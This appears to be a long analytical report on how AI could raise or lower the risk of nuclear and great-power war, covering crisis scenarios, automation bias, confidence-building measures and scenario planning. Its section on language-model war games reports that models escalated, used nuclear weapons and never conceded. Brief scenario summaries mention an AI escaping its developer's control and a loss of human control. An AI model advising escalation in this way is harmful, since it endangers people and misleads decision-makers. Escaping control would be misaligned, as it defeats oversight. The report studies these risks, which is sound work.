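Even a correct judgment about the likely direction of an effect can mislead. Suppose there is a 65% chance that smaller wars raise the yearly risk of great-power war by 5%, and a 35% chance that they lower it by 20%. An analyst could correctly call an increase "likely", but the average value of M would be

0.65 × 1.05 + 0.35 × 0.80 = 0.96,

so she should expect smaller wars to reduce the risk slightly.

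Better verification is one way this could happen. Kempkey and colleagues mention new technical standards for recording where an image or video came from, which could make forgeries easier to detect. If these standards only cancelled the effect of wartime disinformation, M would return to 1. M would fall below 1 only if smaller wars led governments to adopt protections that also helped in other crises. If forged videos raised the risk by 10%, but the protections adopted in response cut it by 15%, M would be 1.10 × 0.85, or about 0.94.

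A smaller war could also change norms about autonomous weapons. If their use alarmed governments enough to agree on limits, great powers might be less likely to fight by accident, but if nobody objected, the war could make such weapons seem acceptable. Researchers could look for evidence of either effect by checking whether governments adopted new restrictions after earlier wars and kept to them in later crises.

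## AI in a nuclear crisis

When two nuclear-armed states confront each other, several of the ways AI could lead to war could combine within days. In a single week, leaders might see forged videos of missile launchers on the move, discover an intruder in their communications network and receive a warning of a nuclear launch. Each event would affect how they interpreted the next. Leaders may have only minutes to find a mistake, unlike with slowly accumulating harms, which a society may have years to repair.

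### The India-Pakistan fighting of May 2025

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 included some of these events. It followed an April attack in which gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and began air strikes on 7 May. Both sides used missiles and large numbers of drones before a ceasefire on 10 May.

During those four days, Indian strikes hit the Nur Khan air base, near the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. A forged video in which a Pakistani military spokesman seemed to admit the loss of two aircraft also spread widely online, and some Indian news outlets treated it as genuine.

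AI's influence on the fighting is mostly inferred. Someone almost certainly used AI to make the video, but there is no public evidence that it changed either government's decisions. The public record also does not establish how much AI contributed to the choice of targets. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting could attack nuclear-related infrastructure and provoke nuclear retaliation, and says India "launched such an attack" in 2025. The location of Nur Khan gives some support to the claim that India attacked nuclear-related infrastructure, but it does not show that AI planned the strike.

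Analytic software may also have helped to keep the peace in a recent crisis between the two countries. It reportedly clarified what was happening at Pakistani military bases, which made it less likely that anyone would mistake routine movements for preparations to use nuclear weapons.

The fighting is good evidence that forged media and strikes near a nuclear headquarters can occur in the same week. But the two governments stopped fighting after four days, so the episode does little to show that AI makes such a crisis more dangerous.

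### How each event changes the next

A hypothetical crisis shows how the pathways could interact. Suppose the leaders of country A normally think there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that country B will launch a nuclear attack on any given day.

On the first day, after a border clash, videos appear online that seem to show B's missile launchers leaving their bases. AI makes such videos cheap to produce in large numbers, and they can reach leaders before intelligence analysts do. An article excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project (2026) argues that fake reports of unlikely events can trigger decisions with grave consequences. A's leaders think such videos are five times as likely to appear if B is preparing an attack as if it is not, so they multiply their odds that B is preparing one by five. Satellite images or software that detects forgeries could correct their estimate, but may do so too late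 if A has already sent out its own launchers in response.

On the second day, engineers find an intruder in A's military communications network. It could be a criminal gang, a spy, or B preparing to cut A's leaders off from their weapons. AI can help attackers exploit software flaws faster, which increases the number of possible culprits. It can also help defenders search their records for signs of who broke in. A's leaders don't know yet, and they raise the odds fourfold.

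On the third day, B uses AI to select targets faster and hits several air bases, one of them near A's nuclear headquarters. The same software could have helped B avoid that base if B had known the headquarters was nearby and wanted to spare it. A's leaders now fear that they could lose the war before they have time to think, and they raise their estimate of the odds of a nuclear attack by another factor of five. Together, the three increases multiply the odds by 5 × 4 × 5, or 100, so the leaders now put the chance at about 1 in 100.

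On the fourth day, an AI system that sorts data from A's radars and satellites reports a missile launch. Suppose this system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. In normal times, the chance that its alarm was real would be

(0.0001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) = 9%.

After the first three days, the same calculation gives a 91% chance that the alarm is real, even though the warning system's reliability has not changed. If the videos were forged and the intruder was a criminal, the correct figure would be only 33%.

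Multiplying the three increases is also valid only if each event provides separate evidence. If the leaders blamed B for the intrusion mainly because the videos had already made them suspicious, they counted the videos twice.

An AI warning system's error rate is uncertain. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz points out that developers would have to train such a system on simulated attacks, because there are almost no real ones to learn from. In 1983 a Soviet warning system, which did not use machine learning, reported an incoming American attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the warning was false. An officer who trusted the machine more, or a system with no officer, might have passed the warning on.

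AI could also give leaders more time to decide. Suppose B's missiles would take ten minutes to reach A. If A's crews need four minutes to detect and assess a launch, and an order to retaliate takes three minutes to reach the forces, A's leader has three minutes to decide. AI that cut detection and assessment to one minute would double that to six. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) warns that faster analysis also leads people to expect a faster response. The extra minutes help only if the leader uses them to check the warning.

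### Human judgement and machine advice

Even a person with full control over the launch decision may judge badly. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that current AI could cause a nuclear war by amplifying people's mental blind spots, speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information. Slovic, a psychologist, has long studied psychic numbing, in which people's concern does not grow in proportion to the number of lives at stake. A leader choosing between two options on a screen might therefore feel little difference between ten thousand deaths and a million.

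Horowitz agrees that psychology and organisations will matter more than the technology itself, but is less pessimistic. He expects armed forces to pass through three periods:

- **Overconfidence.** People trust a new system more than it deserves.
- **Trust gap.** After failures and disappointment, people trust an improved system too little.
- **Calibration.** Experience brings people's trust into line with how well the system works.

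The evidence for overconfidence is fairly strong. Horowitz cites experiments in which people monitored instruments with or without a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those without the aid did better. People with it missed events that it failed to flag, and followed its advice even when other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it. Psychologists call this automation bias. It contributed to American Patriot missile crews firing on friendly aircraft in 2003.

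Too little trust can also be dangerous. During the American Civil War, Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles even though better ones were available. Similarly, a crew that ignored a good warning system could fail to notice that an alarm from an older system was false. Horowitz adds that a small trust gap may still be useful in nuclear warning because it protects against automation bias.

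His strongest reason for optimism is that armed forces want their weapons to work and do not want to give up control of them. They test new systems and can train operators to recognise automation bias. Human crews also make mistakes, especially when tired or angry, and good software could prevent some of them.

It is less clear whether nuclear forces will ever learn how far to trust AI. Drivers learn this about a navigation app because they use it every day and soon find out when it is wrong. Nuclear crises are rare, and most officers will never experience one. Armed forces can practise with simulations, but these may leave out whatever makes the next crisis unusual. If developers replace the software every year, some of what officers have learned will also be out of date. This is a good reason to give Slovic and Lin's warning more weight in nuclear crises than in ordinary military work.

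How soon the problem arises depends on how quickly militaries adopt AI in their nuclear forces. The Arms Control Association describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to put AI into nuclear command systems. Scharre and Depp (2026) are more cautious. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, they review their 2024 argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command would bring both opportunities and risks. They found that, as of June 2026, nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, though work continued on some, such as the cybersecurity of nuclear communications. The Pentagon was concentrating its AI work on planning, intelligence analysis and office work, and had used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for operations in Iran.

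A more detailed account suggests that AI will first affect a nuclear crisis through its use in conventional forces and intelligence reports. A promise to keep AI out of the launch decision would not cover either of these uses.

### Machine-made forecasts in leaders' hands

Generative AI could also write the forecasts that leaders read during a crisis. Planners have traditionally separated forecasting, which estimates how likely an event is, from foresight, which explores possible futures to reduce surprise. Generative AI can blur the two. If an officer asks it to imagine how a crisis might develop, it may produce a vivid simulation of a missile attack and give it an exact probability. Leaders short of time may mistake this exploration for a definitive prediction.

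AI could make a nuclear crisis worse. Planners who see hundreds of simulations end in nuclear war may come to regard war as a normal outcome and write plans that assume it. Software may also put a clear label on behaviour that is meant to be ambiguous. In June 2025, Iran responded to American air strikes by attacking an American base in Qatar, but calibrated the attack to avoid casualties. Human analysts understood this as restraint, while a system that classified events by type might have reported only that Iran had attacked.

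The greatest danger is that two such systems could react to each other, because each side's precautions look threatening to the other. Suppose each country's system puts the chance of an attack at 20% plus half of the rival system's estimate. Both estimates then settle at 40%. If each system adds nine tenths of the rival's estimate instead of half, both climb to 100%, even if neither government wants a war.

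These arguments are plausible, but they rest on psychology and invented scenarios, because nobody has observed leaders using generative AI in a real nuclear crisis. In 2024, the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, hosted a simulation of a crisis over Taiwan. The participants, however, delayed their decisions while they examined the reasoning behind the AI's recommendations, instead of trusting it blindly. That delay could help in some crises and do harm in others.

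AI systems have a good record of forecasting events a few months ahead, but there have been far too few nuclear crises to test them on. Leaders can therefore learn little from that record about how much to trust these systems in a nuclear crisis.

Generative AI could help prevent a war. Because it does not feel fear or anger, it may help leaders see events from a rival's point of view and find ways to back down. For instance, officials could ask it for the strongest argument that a rival is not planning an attack, as well as the argument that it is. Whether AI narrows or widens leaders' choices may depend largely on what they ask it to do.

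### Experiments with language models

Researchers have tested how language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, behave in simulated crises. Experiments published in 2024 raised the first concerns. In war games between invented countries, most models escalated, and a few games ended with the use of nuclear weapons. In a game without nuclear options, about a conflict between the United States and China, models could be more aggressive than national security experts. Companies have since replaced those models, but experiments with newer ones have also found escalation.

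Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it would do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a side's chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only that side about the replacement.

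The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model ever made a concession, although eight of the options allowed it. The most conciliatory action any took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of all choices.

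Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons. It used them in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war in two games, both times because a simulated accident escalated the action it had chosen. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. These games illustrate how an accident does far more harm once a country has already escalated this far. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

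*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment with simpler questions. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, including 76 about escalation. The researchers turned the full set into 9,514 questions by changing the country that the model advised and adding sentences about the threat. They asked eight American and Chinese models each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening conventional or nuclear force, or using either.

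The models recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of these answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together made up 8% of answers from ERNIE and 23% from GLM, both Chinese models.

The share of nuclear answers also varied widely by country. Averaged across the models, nuclear options made up 31% of answers when the model advised North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. India's share was among the lowest. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack.

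The answers also varied when a question was repeated. A model's five answers all agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% they included both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. An official who asks only once would not see this variation, and one who wants support for a nuclear threat could keep asking until a model recommends it. If a model recommends a threat 20% of the time, the chance that it does so at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%.

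The two experiments seem to conflict on how readily models use nuclear weapons. Part of the gap comes from repetition, because Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A 2% chance on each turn would lead to nuclear use in 28% of games, still far below the 64% for GPT-5.2, which was tested in both experiments. The rest of the gap probably comes from the set-up, since Payne's models were trying to win games against opponents that threatened them, while Jensen's answered single questions with nothing at stake.

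Neither experiment shows how AI would affect a real crisis. Payne's 21 games are a small sample, so the 7% for Gemini represents a single game. Jensen and colleagues had no human experts' answers to compare with the models', and the five options they gave the models left out actions such as private messages and requests for more information. When they added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, models chose it 19% of the time. AI companies have since released newer models.

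No leader received the advice in this research, which is its most important gap. An aggressive recommendation could push a leader towards war, but it might also make her distrust the software. To learn how leaders would respond, researchers would have to give different AI advice to people in a simulated crisis and compare their decisions. The results so far are still strong evidence against relying on a single answer from a language model in a crisis.

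### The formula in "Converging Risks"

The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank that researchers from the Manhattan Project founded in 1945, held workshops on AI and global security with more than 300 people. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, paid for the project. The resulting report, *Converging Risks*, applies to AI the formula that Cox criticised as a measure of terrorism risk:

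risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence.

Threat means the people or states that might cause harm, along with their intentions and abilities. Vulnerability means the weaknesses that let them succeed, and consequence means the resulting harm. In a nuclear crisis, a hotline reduces vulnerability to misunderstanding, and a limit on the number of warheads reduces the possible consequences.

The formula helps identify places to intervene, but the Federation of American Scientists accepts that its three factors are not independent. AI makes this problem worse because it can change all three at once. It may strengthen attackers, make military systems harder to understand and leave less time to contain a failure. Because the formula multiplies the factors, the risk would rise by 73% if AI raised each one by 20% (1.2^3 ≈ 1.73), but three government offices that each monitored one factor might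 all report only a modest change.

The formula is more misleading when nobody knows how capable AI will become. Suppose there is an equal chance that AI leaves all three factors at 1 or raises all three to 3. Each factor then averages 2, and multiplying the averages gives a risk of 8. But the risk will be either 1 or 27, which averages 14. Multiplying the averages therefore underestimates the average risk by almost half, because AI raises all three factors together.

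The formula can also make a harmful policy look good. Suppose a government installs an AI warning system that halves its vulnerability to surprise attack. If the threat and the expected consequences stay the same, this halves the risk. But if the rival sees the system as preparation for war and puts its own missiles on high alert, the threat might rise by 50%. If both sides also have less time to stop a conflict from spreading, the expected consequences might rise by 50% too. The new risk would then be 0.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 1.13 times the old one.

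Separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress, like the LEAP panel's, avoid the mistake of averaging the two scenarios. A forecaster judging a policy also has to consider how a rival would respond to it.

### Confidence-building measures

Confidence-building measures are steps that rivals take to reduce the risk of accidental war. They are usually less formal than arms control treaties. Horowitz lists four common types: sharing information, allowing inspections and observers, agreeing on rules for military operations, and limiting how ready forces are to fight. In an AI crisis, these measures could make each event less likely to lead to the next.

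The invented crisis gives an idea of which links matter most. After the alarm on the fourth day, A's leaders thought there was a 91% chance that the attack was real. The table shows how that figure would change if they learned more before deciding.

| What A's leaders learn | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 91% |
| The intruder was a criminal | 71% |
| The videos were forged | 66% |
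| Both of these | 33% |
| A second, independent warning system detects no launch | 9% |

The second warning system helps most, provided it is as accurate as the first and does not share its flaws. The two might share flaws if they used the same AI model. The leaders also need time to consult the second system, which supports the Arms Control Association's proposal that states move away from plans for prompt nuclear retaliation. A state that doesn't have to launch within minutes can check its warnings.

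Governments have made the most progress on human control of nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have committed to it in some form. Scharre and Depp consider China's public agreement with the United States in November 2024 a valuable first step that needs much more work. The Arms Control Association thinks the principle is necessary but not enough, because states have not agreed what it means or how to enforce it. The principle would not have helped in the invented crisis, because people were in control throughout but had bad information.

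The Association therefore proposes talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. A firebreak could stop targeting software from selecting sites near nuclear command posts, but its designers would need to know where the posts were. India and Pakistan already exchange lists of their nuclear installations every January, under a 1988 agreement not to attack them. A similar exchange could cover command posts, but a state that feared a first strike would be reluctant to reveal their locations.

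Horowitz suggests an agreement on incidents with autonomous systems, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. The United States and the Soviet Union used that agreement to share information and notify each other about naval movements, which he thinks made accidental conflict slightly less likely. A government whose drone crossed a border because of a software fault could use a similar channel to explain what happened.

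If a government says that a drone attack was an accident, its rival might not believe it. Nobody can tell by looking at a drone how autonomously it acted, and a government that attacked deliberately could also blame its software. Payne's simulation had the same problem, since only the side that had an accident knew it was one. Sharing test results or technical details in advance would make a later explanation more credible, but it could also help a rival improve its own weapons. Horowitz therefore expects an agreement to share such information to work best in peacetime.

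The states that most need these measures may be the least willing to accept them, because fear of a first strike makes automatic retaliation more attractive. Simple communication channels may be easier to agree on. In May 2025, senior Indian and Pakistani officers arranged the ceasefire over an existing military hotline, and using it did not require either country to reveal anything about its AI.

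## Planning for several futures instead of one

A government that cannot forecast AI's effects can compare how its plans would work in several possible futures, without having to guess which one will happen. But it still has to choose which futures to consider, and a poor choice can mislead it as badly as a wrong forecast.

### Eight worlds for American strategy

In January 2026 Jake Sullivan, who was US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems for the US government, published *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* in *Foreign Affairs*. They argue that confident advice about AI rests on hidden answers to three questions:

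- Will AI accelerate towards superintelligence, or will it remain "bounded and jagged", with limits and uneven abilities?
- Will breakthroughs be easy or hard for rivals to copy?
- Is China racing to build the most advanced AI, or mainly putting existing AI to use?

Two possible answers to each question give 2 × 2 × 2, or eight, worlds.

| World | AI progress | Copying | China | Main advice for the United States |
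|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Consider a new Manhattan Project, tighten export controls to the limit and explore mutual restraint with China |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Protect the lead, slow down for safety and share selectively with allies |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Keep racing, but build defences against AI-enabled attacks and work with China to keep AI from rogue states |
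| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Either hold back or use a brief lead to strengthen defences or block rivals |
| 5 | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Fund research and industry steadily, spread American AI early and keep export controls |
| 6 | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Concentrate on safety and shared prosperity, and offer partners access |
| 7 | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Make AI exports central to foreign policy and license safe models widely |
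| 8 | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the global default |

Sullivan and Feldman want officials to pick the world they think most likely, test each policy against it, and then hedge against the most dangerous worlds, such as World One. They also want the government to have a plan ready for all eight. Some priorities, such as computing power, energy and basic research, hold in most of the worlds, but export controls do not. They are essential in World One, but in World Seven they might even hurt American exports while China copied the technology anyway.

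A government that plans for the average of expert forecasts could be preparing for a future that few experts expect. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (Brandt and Segal), a survey for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports 362 responses from the spring of 2026. For 2035, 46% of respondents expected that only two or three actors would be able to build the most advanced AI, and 54% expected that dozens would. Only 10% gave an answer near the middle of the scale.

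Sullivan and Feldman define success mainly as American advantage, so their advice may not always favour international stability. For example, they say that if the United States reached superintelligence first in World One, it would have to decide whether to stop others from following. Chinese leaders who expected that decision might consider a preventive attack.

American policy can also affect which world comes about. Sullivan and Feldman accept that export controls make copying harder, and that China would probably start racing if the United States achieved superintelligence. A crash programme designed for World One could therefore help create that world.

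### Five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations

Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, tell detailed stories instead of filling in a grid. They wrote five scenarios for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, and gave each one two endings:

- **Plateau.** AI progress stalls. AI becomes an ordinary tool, or freely available models fuel a wave of cybercrime.
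- **Big AI.** A few American companies dominate. Europe builds a competitive alternative, or the companies use its dependence on them to resist regulation.
- **Diplomacy.** An AI system escapes its developer's control, which pushes governments to cooperate. They agree on a licensing treaty, or drift back into competition.
- **Arms race.** The United States and China start secret AI projects. They go to war over Taiwan, or settle into a tense balance with Europe as a third bloc.
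- **Take-off.** AI speeds up its own development. The result is great abundance, or the loss of human control.

The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. The team discarded any of the 512 possible combinations of answers that it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It grouped the rest into about ten stories and revised them with help from 20 outside experts. The first draft of the arms race story assumed that competition would lead to acute conflict, but the team added an ending without a war in response to the experts' comments.

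The plateau scenario includes dates, so it can be checked against events. In it, by late 2026, developers have run short of good training data, investors have lost interest, and progress has slowed. Defence analysts no longer expect AI to provide a decisive military edge, so talk of an arms race has faded. In 2027 a fictional company called FrontierAI gambles on a training run with five times as much computing power as any public model has used.

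In one ending, the gamble fails, AI shares crash, and people get used to AI as a helpful technology with familiar limits. In the other, the gamble succeeds, and a rival soon matches the result with a model that anyone can download. By December 2027, outsiders have removed that model's safeguards, and criminals use it to attack companies and local governments. Major powers often ignore attacks on their rivals, and relations between them worsen. A few years of slow progress therefore don't guarantee stability in this scenario.

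### Which scenarios events have made less likely

Events up to December 2026 count heavily against the plateau scenario's timetable. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of five scenarios for British officials, reports that in March 2024 the best models could complete software tasks on their own that take a person about 4 minutes, with a 50% success rate. By February 2026, they could complete 12-hour tasks at the same success rate. Capital spending by the largest technology companies more than doubled between 2023 and 2025. In the autumn of 2026, when the scenario expected progress to be flattening out, AI proved two of the most famous conjectures in mathematics.

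A later or weaker version of the plateau is still possible. In the plateau scenario, models are very good at mathematics and programming, where software can check their answers, but their skill does not carry over to other work. The gap Kapoor and colleagues see between checkable and open-ended tasks fits this scenario.

An important assumption of the Big AI scenario, that Chinese companies are more than a year behind by early 2027, also looks less likely. Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind, and the Government Office for Science adds that China now leads in models that anyone can download.

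The evidence on the other three scenarios is weaker. In Diplomacy, the American and Chinese presidents set up a hotline only after an AI system escapes in 2027, but the real governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents in September 2026. This is slight evidence for the cooperation in that scenario, although the agreement places no limits on AI. Outsiders cannot easily check whether either country has begun a secret project, as happens in Arms race. AI's success in mathematics does not show that it is now speeding up all of AI research, as happens in Take-off.

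Sullivan and Feldman's worlds are harder to test because they have no dates. Their "bounded and jagged" AI may excel at mathematics and still struggle with judgement, so the mathematical proofs AI produced in 2026 do not rule out Worlds Five to Eight.

### Robust decision-making

RAND researchers developed robust decision-making, which starts with a plan instead of a forecast. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how analysts use a computer model to test the plan under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions. They look for what the failures have in common, change the plan to avoid them, and test it again. The aim is a plan that does tolerably well in most futures, even if it is not the best in any of them.

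In 2007 RAND applied the method to a Californian water agency's long-range plan. In nearly 120 of 200 scenarios, the plan cost at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate. Three conditions explained these failures: less rain, less of it reaching underground reserves, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water. The plan did very badly only if all three occurred together. If the agency took the same first steps but checked its supplies every five years and acted when a shortfall grew too large, the number of failures fell to about 30. The agency chose a version with extra recycling and storage, which failed in 25 scenarios.

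The same approach can compare policies for missile submarines. Suppose a nuclear-armed state can keep its present plan, hedge by also paying for decoys and designs for mobile launchers, or overhaul its whole force immediately. The state gives each policy three illustrative scores out of 100, for the stability it would produce under slow, steady and rapid AI progress.

| Policy | Slow | Steady | Rapid | Average | Largest regret |
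|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the plan | 100 | 90 | 20 | 70 | 70 |
| Hedge | 75 | 70 | 60 | 68 | 30 |
| Overhaul | 30 | 50 | 90 | 57 | 70 |

Regret is the gap between a policy's score and the best score available in the same future. If progress is rapid, keeping the plan scores 20 and an overhaul scores 90, so keeping the plan has a regret of 70. Hedging has regrets of 25, 20 and 30 across the three futures. Keeping the plan has the best average score, but hedging has the smallest worst-case regret. Hedging is also the only policy that scores at least 50 in every future.

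The averages treat the three futures as equally likely. If the government instead gives rapid progress a probability r and divides the rest equally between slow and steady progress, keeping the plan has the best average when r is below 36%. Hedging is best between 36% and 52%, and an overhaul is best above 52%. Two ministers who put r at 10% and 30% can therefore agree to keep the plan. If their estimates are 30% and 40%, the disagreement is worth resolving because it changes which option is best.

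### Attaching indicator questions to each future

Planners need a way to tell when to change their plans. Sullivan and Feldman want intelligence agencies to watch how fast AI improves, how quickly rivals copy it and where China invests, and to update the odds of each possible future. Forecasters could turn these signals into indicator questions, which are short-range questions that have clear answers and are more likely to resolve "yes" in some futures than in others. They could then score the forecasts within a year or two.

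One of the Centre for Future Generations' nine factors suggests a question about stability: by the end of 2027, will the American and Chinese governments each have publicly committed more than $10 billion to a project for outpacing the other in AI? Suppose a forecaster gives the arms-race future a 20% chance. She thinks the answer would be "yes" with a probability of 60% in that future and 15% in the others. Her forecast for the question is

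0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 15% = 24%.

If the answer is "yes", the chance of the arms-race future rises to 0.12 ÷ 0.24, or 50%. If it is "no", the chance falls to about 11%. In the centre's scenario, however, both projects begin in secret. A forecaster who expects such secrecy would put the chance of a "yes" in the arms-race future below 60%, and a "no" would then lower her estimate of that future by less.

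The Brier score would apply to her 24%, but not directly to the 60% and 15% that link the question to the future. Testing those links would take many questions, and she should not count each as independent evidence, because rising tension might affect the answers to several of them. Success on such questions would also be weak evidence of long-range skill, since the accurate forecasters in the 2022 tournament had no distinctive view of 2100.

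The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* shows what regular monitoring might look like. It weighs three projections of AI progress and uses AI to follow relevant news, and human experts review the results. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, warns that without steady funding and skilled analysts, monitoring of indicators becomes a series of occasional reviews that give no early warning.

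Mengesha also proposes that AI companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies register in advance what they would do in a range of scenarios and what would trigger each action. They could forfeit a bond if they failed to act. This would help prevent officials from arguing about what a warning means after they see it. Rival states would probably share less, but an agreement to explain certain military responses in advance could serve as a confidence-building measure.

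### Objections and replies

A handful of scenarios cannot cover the ways pathways combine. The Centre for Future Generations reduced 512 combinations to ten endings, and even those 512 leave out differences of degree. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* therefore recommends generating thousands of scenarios instead of preparing for the one to three most likely.

Robust decision-making can do this, and in the water study it found a dangerous combination nobody had singled out. But the analysts had a usable model of rainfall, supply and demand. Nobody has a comparable model of how forged videos, cyberattacks and great-power tension lead to war, so the number of simulated wars would be weak evidence of the real risk.

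Vivid stories also seem more likely than they are. The arms race ends in war only after a theft of AI models, new export restrictions, a failed peace offer and several other events, and each added event makes the whole story less probable. Presenting several conflicting stories may weaken this effect, but the evidence is mixed. Phadnis (2017) found two earlier experiments on whether scenarios changed people's confidence in their judgements, with opposite results.

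A more basic problem is that choosing scenarios requires judgements of probability, even if nobody states them. Neither the Centre for Future Generations nor the Government Office for Science gives likelihoods. But the centre discarded as unrealistic every combination in which the United States and China had an AI arms race without AI that could greatly speed up its own development. Sullivan and Feldman's World Five describes a very similar future, with a long and costly race over AI that never becomes superintelligent. A government that used only the centre's scenarios would not prepare for that future.

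The centre also left out futures in which anyone can download powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows. It did so because it judged misuse more relevant to policy, not because it thought these futures unlikely. That is reasonable if the aim is to find dangers, but it could make open models look more dangerous than they are.

The number of scenarios of each kind can mislead readers too. AI research accelerates itself in three of the centre's five scenarios, while only one of the British government's five involves a take-off. A reader who treated every scenario as equally likely would infer a 60% chance of very rapid progress from one set and 20% from the other. The definitions differ, but the gap comes mostly from which scenarios each team chose to write.

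Planners can reply by stating their probabilities, or by testing whether a decision changes across a range of them. In the submarine example, they need to know only whether the chance of rapid progress is below 36%, between 36% and 52%, or above 52%. Others can then challenge the assumptions, though the answer still depends on the scores in the table, which may be just as uncertain as the probabilities.

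Robust policies can also have drawbacks. Hedging gives up 25 points if AI progress is slow, and a government might pay for decoys and launchers that it never needs. Mengesha points out that preparing for shocks benefits society as a whole, while the organisations that slow down or keep spare capacity bear the costs. Each organisation therefore has a reason to leave the preparation to others.

Adaptive plans reduce the cost by postponing some of the spending. The water agency removed about three quarters of the failures just by monitoring its supplies and responding when necessary. This works only if the warning comes early enough. With five years' warning of a new sensor that can detect submarines, a navy can wait to install decoys if that takes two years, but it cannot wait to build new submarines if that takes 15. Early spending should go mainly to whatever takes longest to build, and to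 designs that keep later choices open.

### Evidence that such exercises improve decisions

There is little direct evidence on the effects of scenario planning, and almost none of it concerns war. Phadnis found only three earlier experiments on whether it affected managers' judgement, and all of them used students. Two gave conflicting results about confidence. The third found that scenarios made people less sensitive to how a choice was worded and led them to rate their own decisions more highly. A field study linked scenario planning to faster company growth, but that may be because well-run companies are more likely to plan.

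*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) reports the most relevant experiment, in which people managed a fictional fishery using either scenarios or probability forecasts. Those given scenarios more often chose strategies that did well across the full range of uncertainty, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst cases. This is good evidence that scenarios can change choices, but whether the new choices are better depends on how likely the worst cases are. In the submarine example, a government confident that AI progress would be slow should not hedge.

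Lempert and colleagues also describe the US Congress's 2007 debate over whether to renew federal terrorism insurance. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office found that the insurance would cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND tested thousands of combinations of 17 assumptions and found that the insurance would save money at almost any other level of compensation, and Congress renewed it.

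The analysis was useful because it exposed an assumption that could have reversed the decision. But this does not show that RAND's work changed any votes, and the researchers describing this success helped develop the method.

The British government updated its AI scenarios partly because departments regularly asked for them. These requests show that officials find the scenarios useful, but they don't show that the scenarios have improved policy. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* warns that even well-made scenarios can fail to influence policy if they contain irrelevant information, lack support or have no clear place in an organisation's work.

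Researchers could test these methods on decisions whose results arrive within a year or two, such as how many spare parts a navy should keep or how to protect a power grid from cyberattacks. Some planning teams would receive a single forecast, others several scenarios, and others scenarios with indicator questions. Comparing the costs and failures of their plans would show whether the extra work helped. However, a method that improved these decisions might still fail in a nuclear crisis that nobody imagined.
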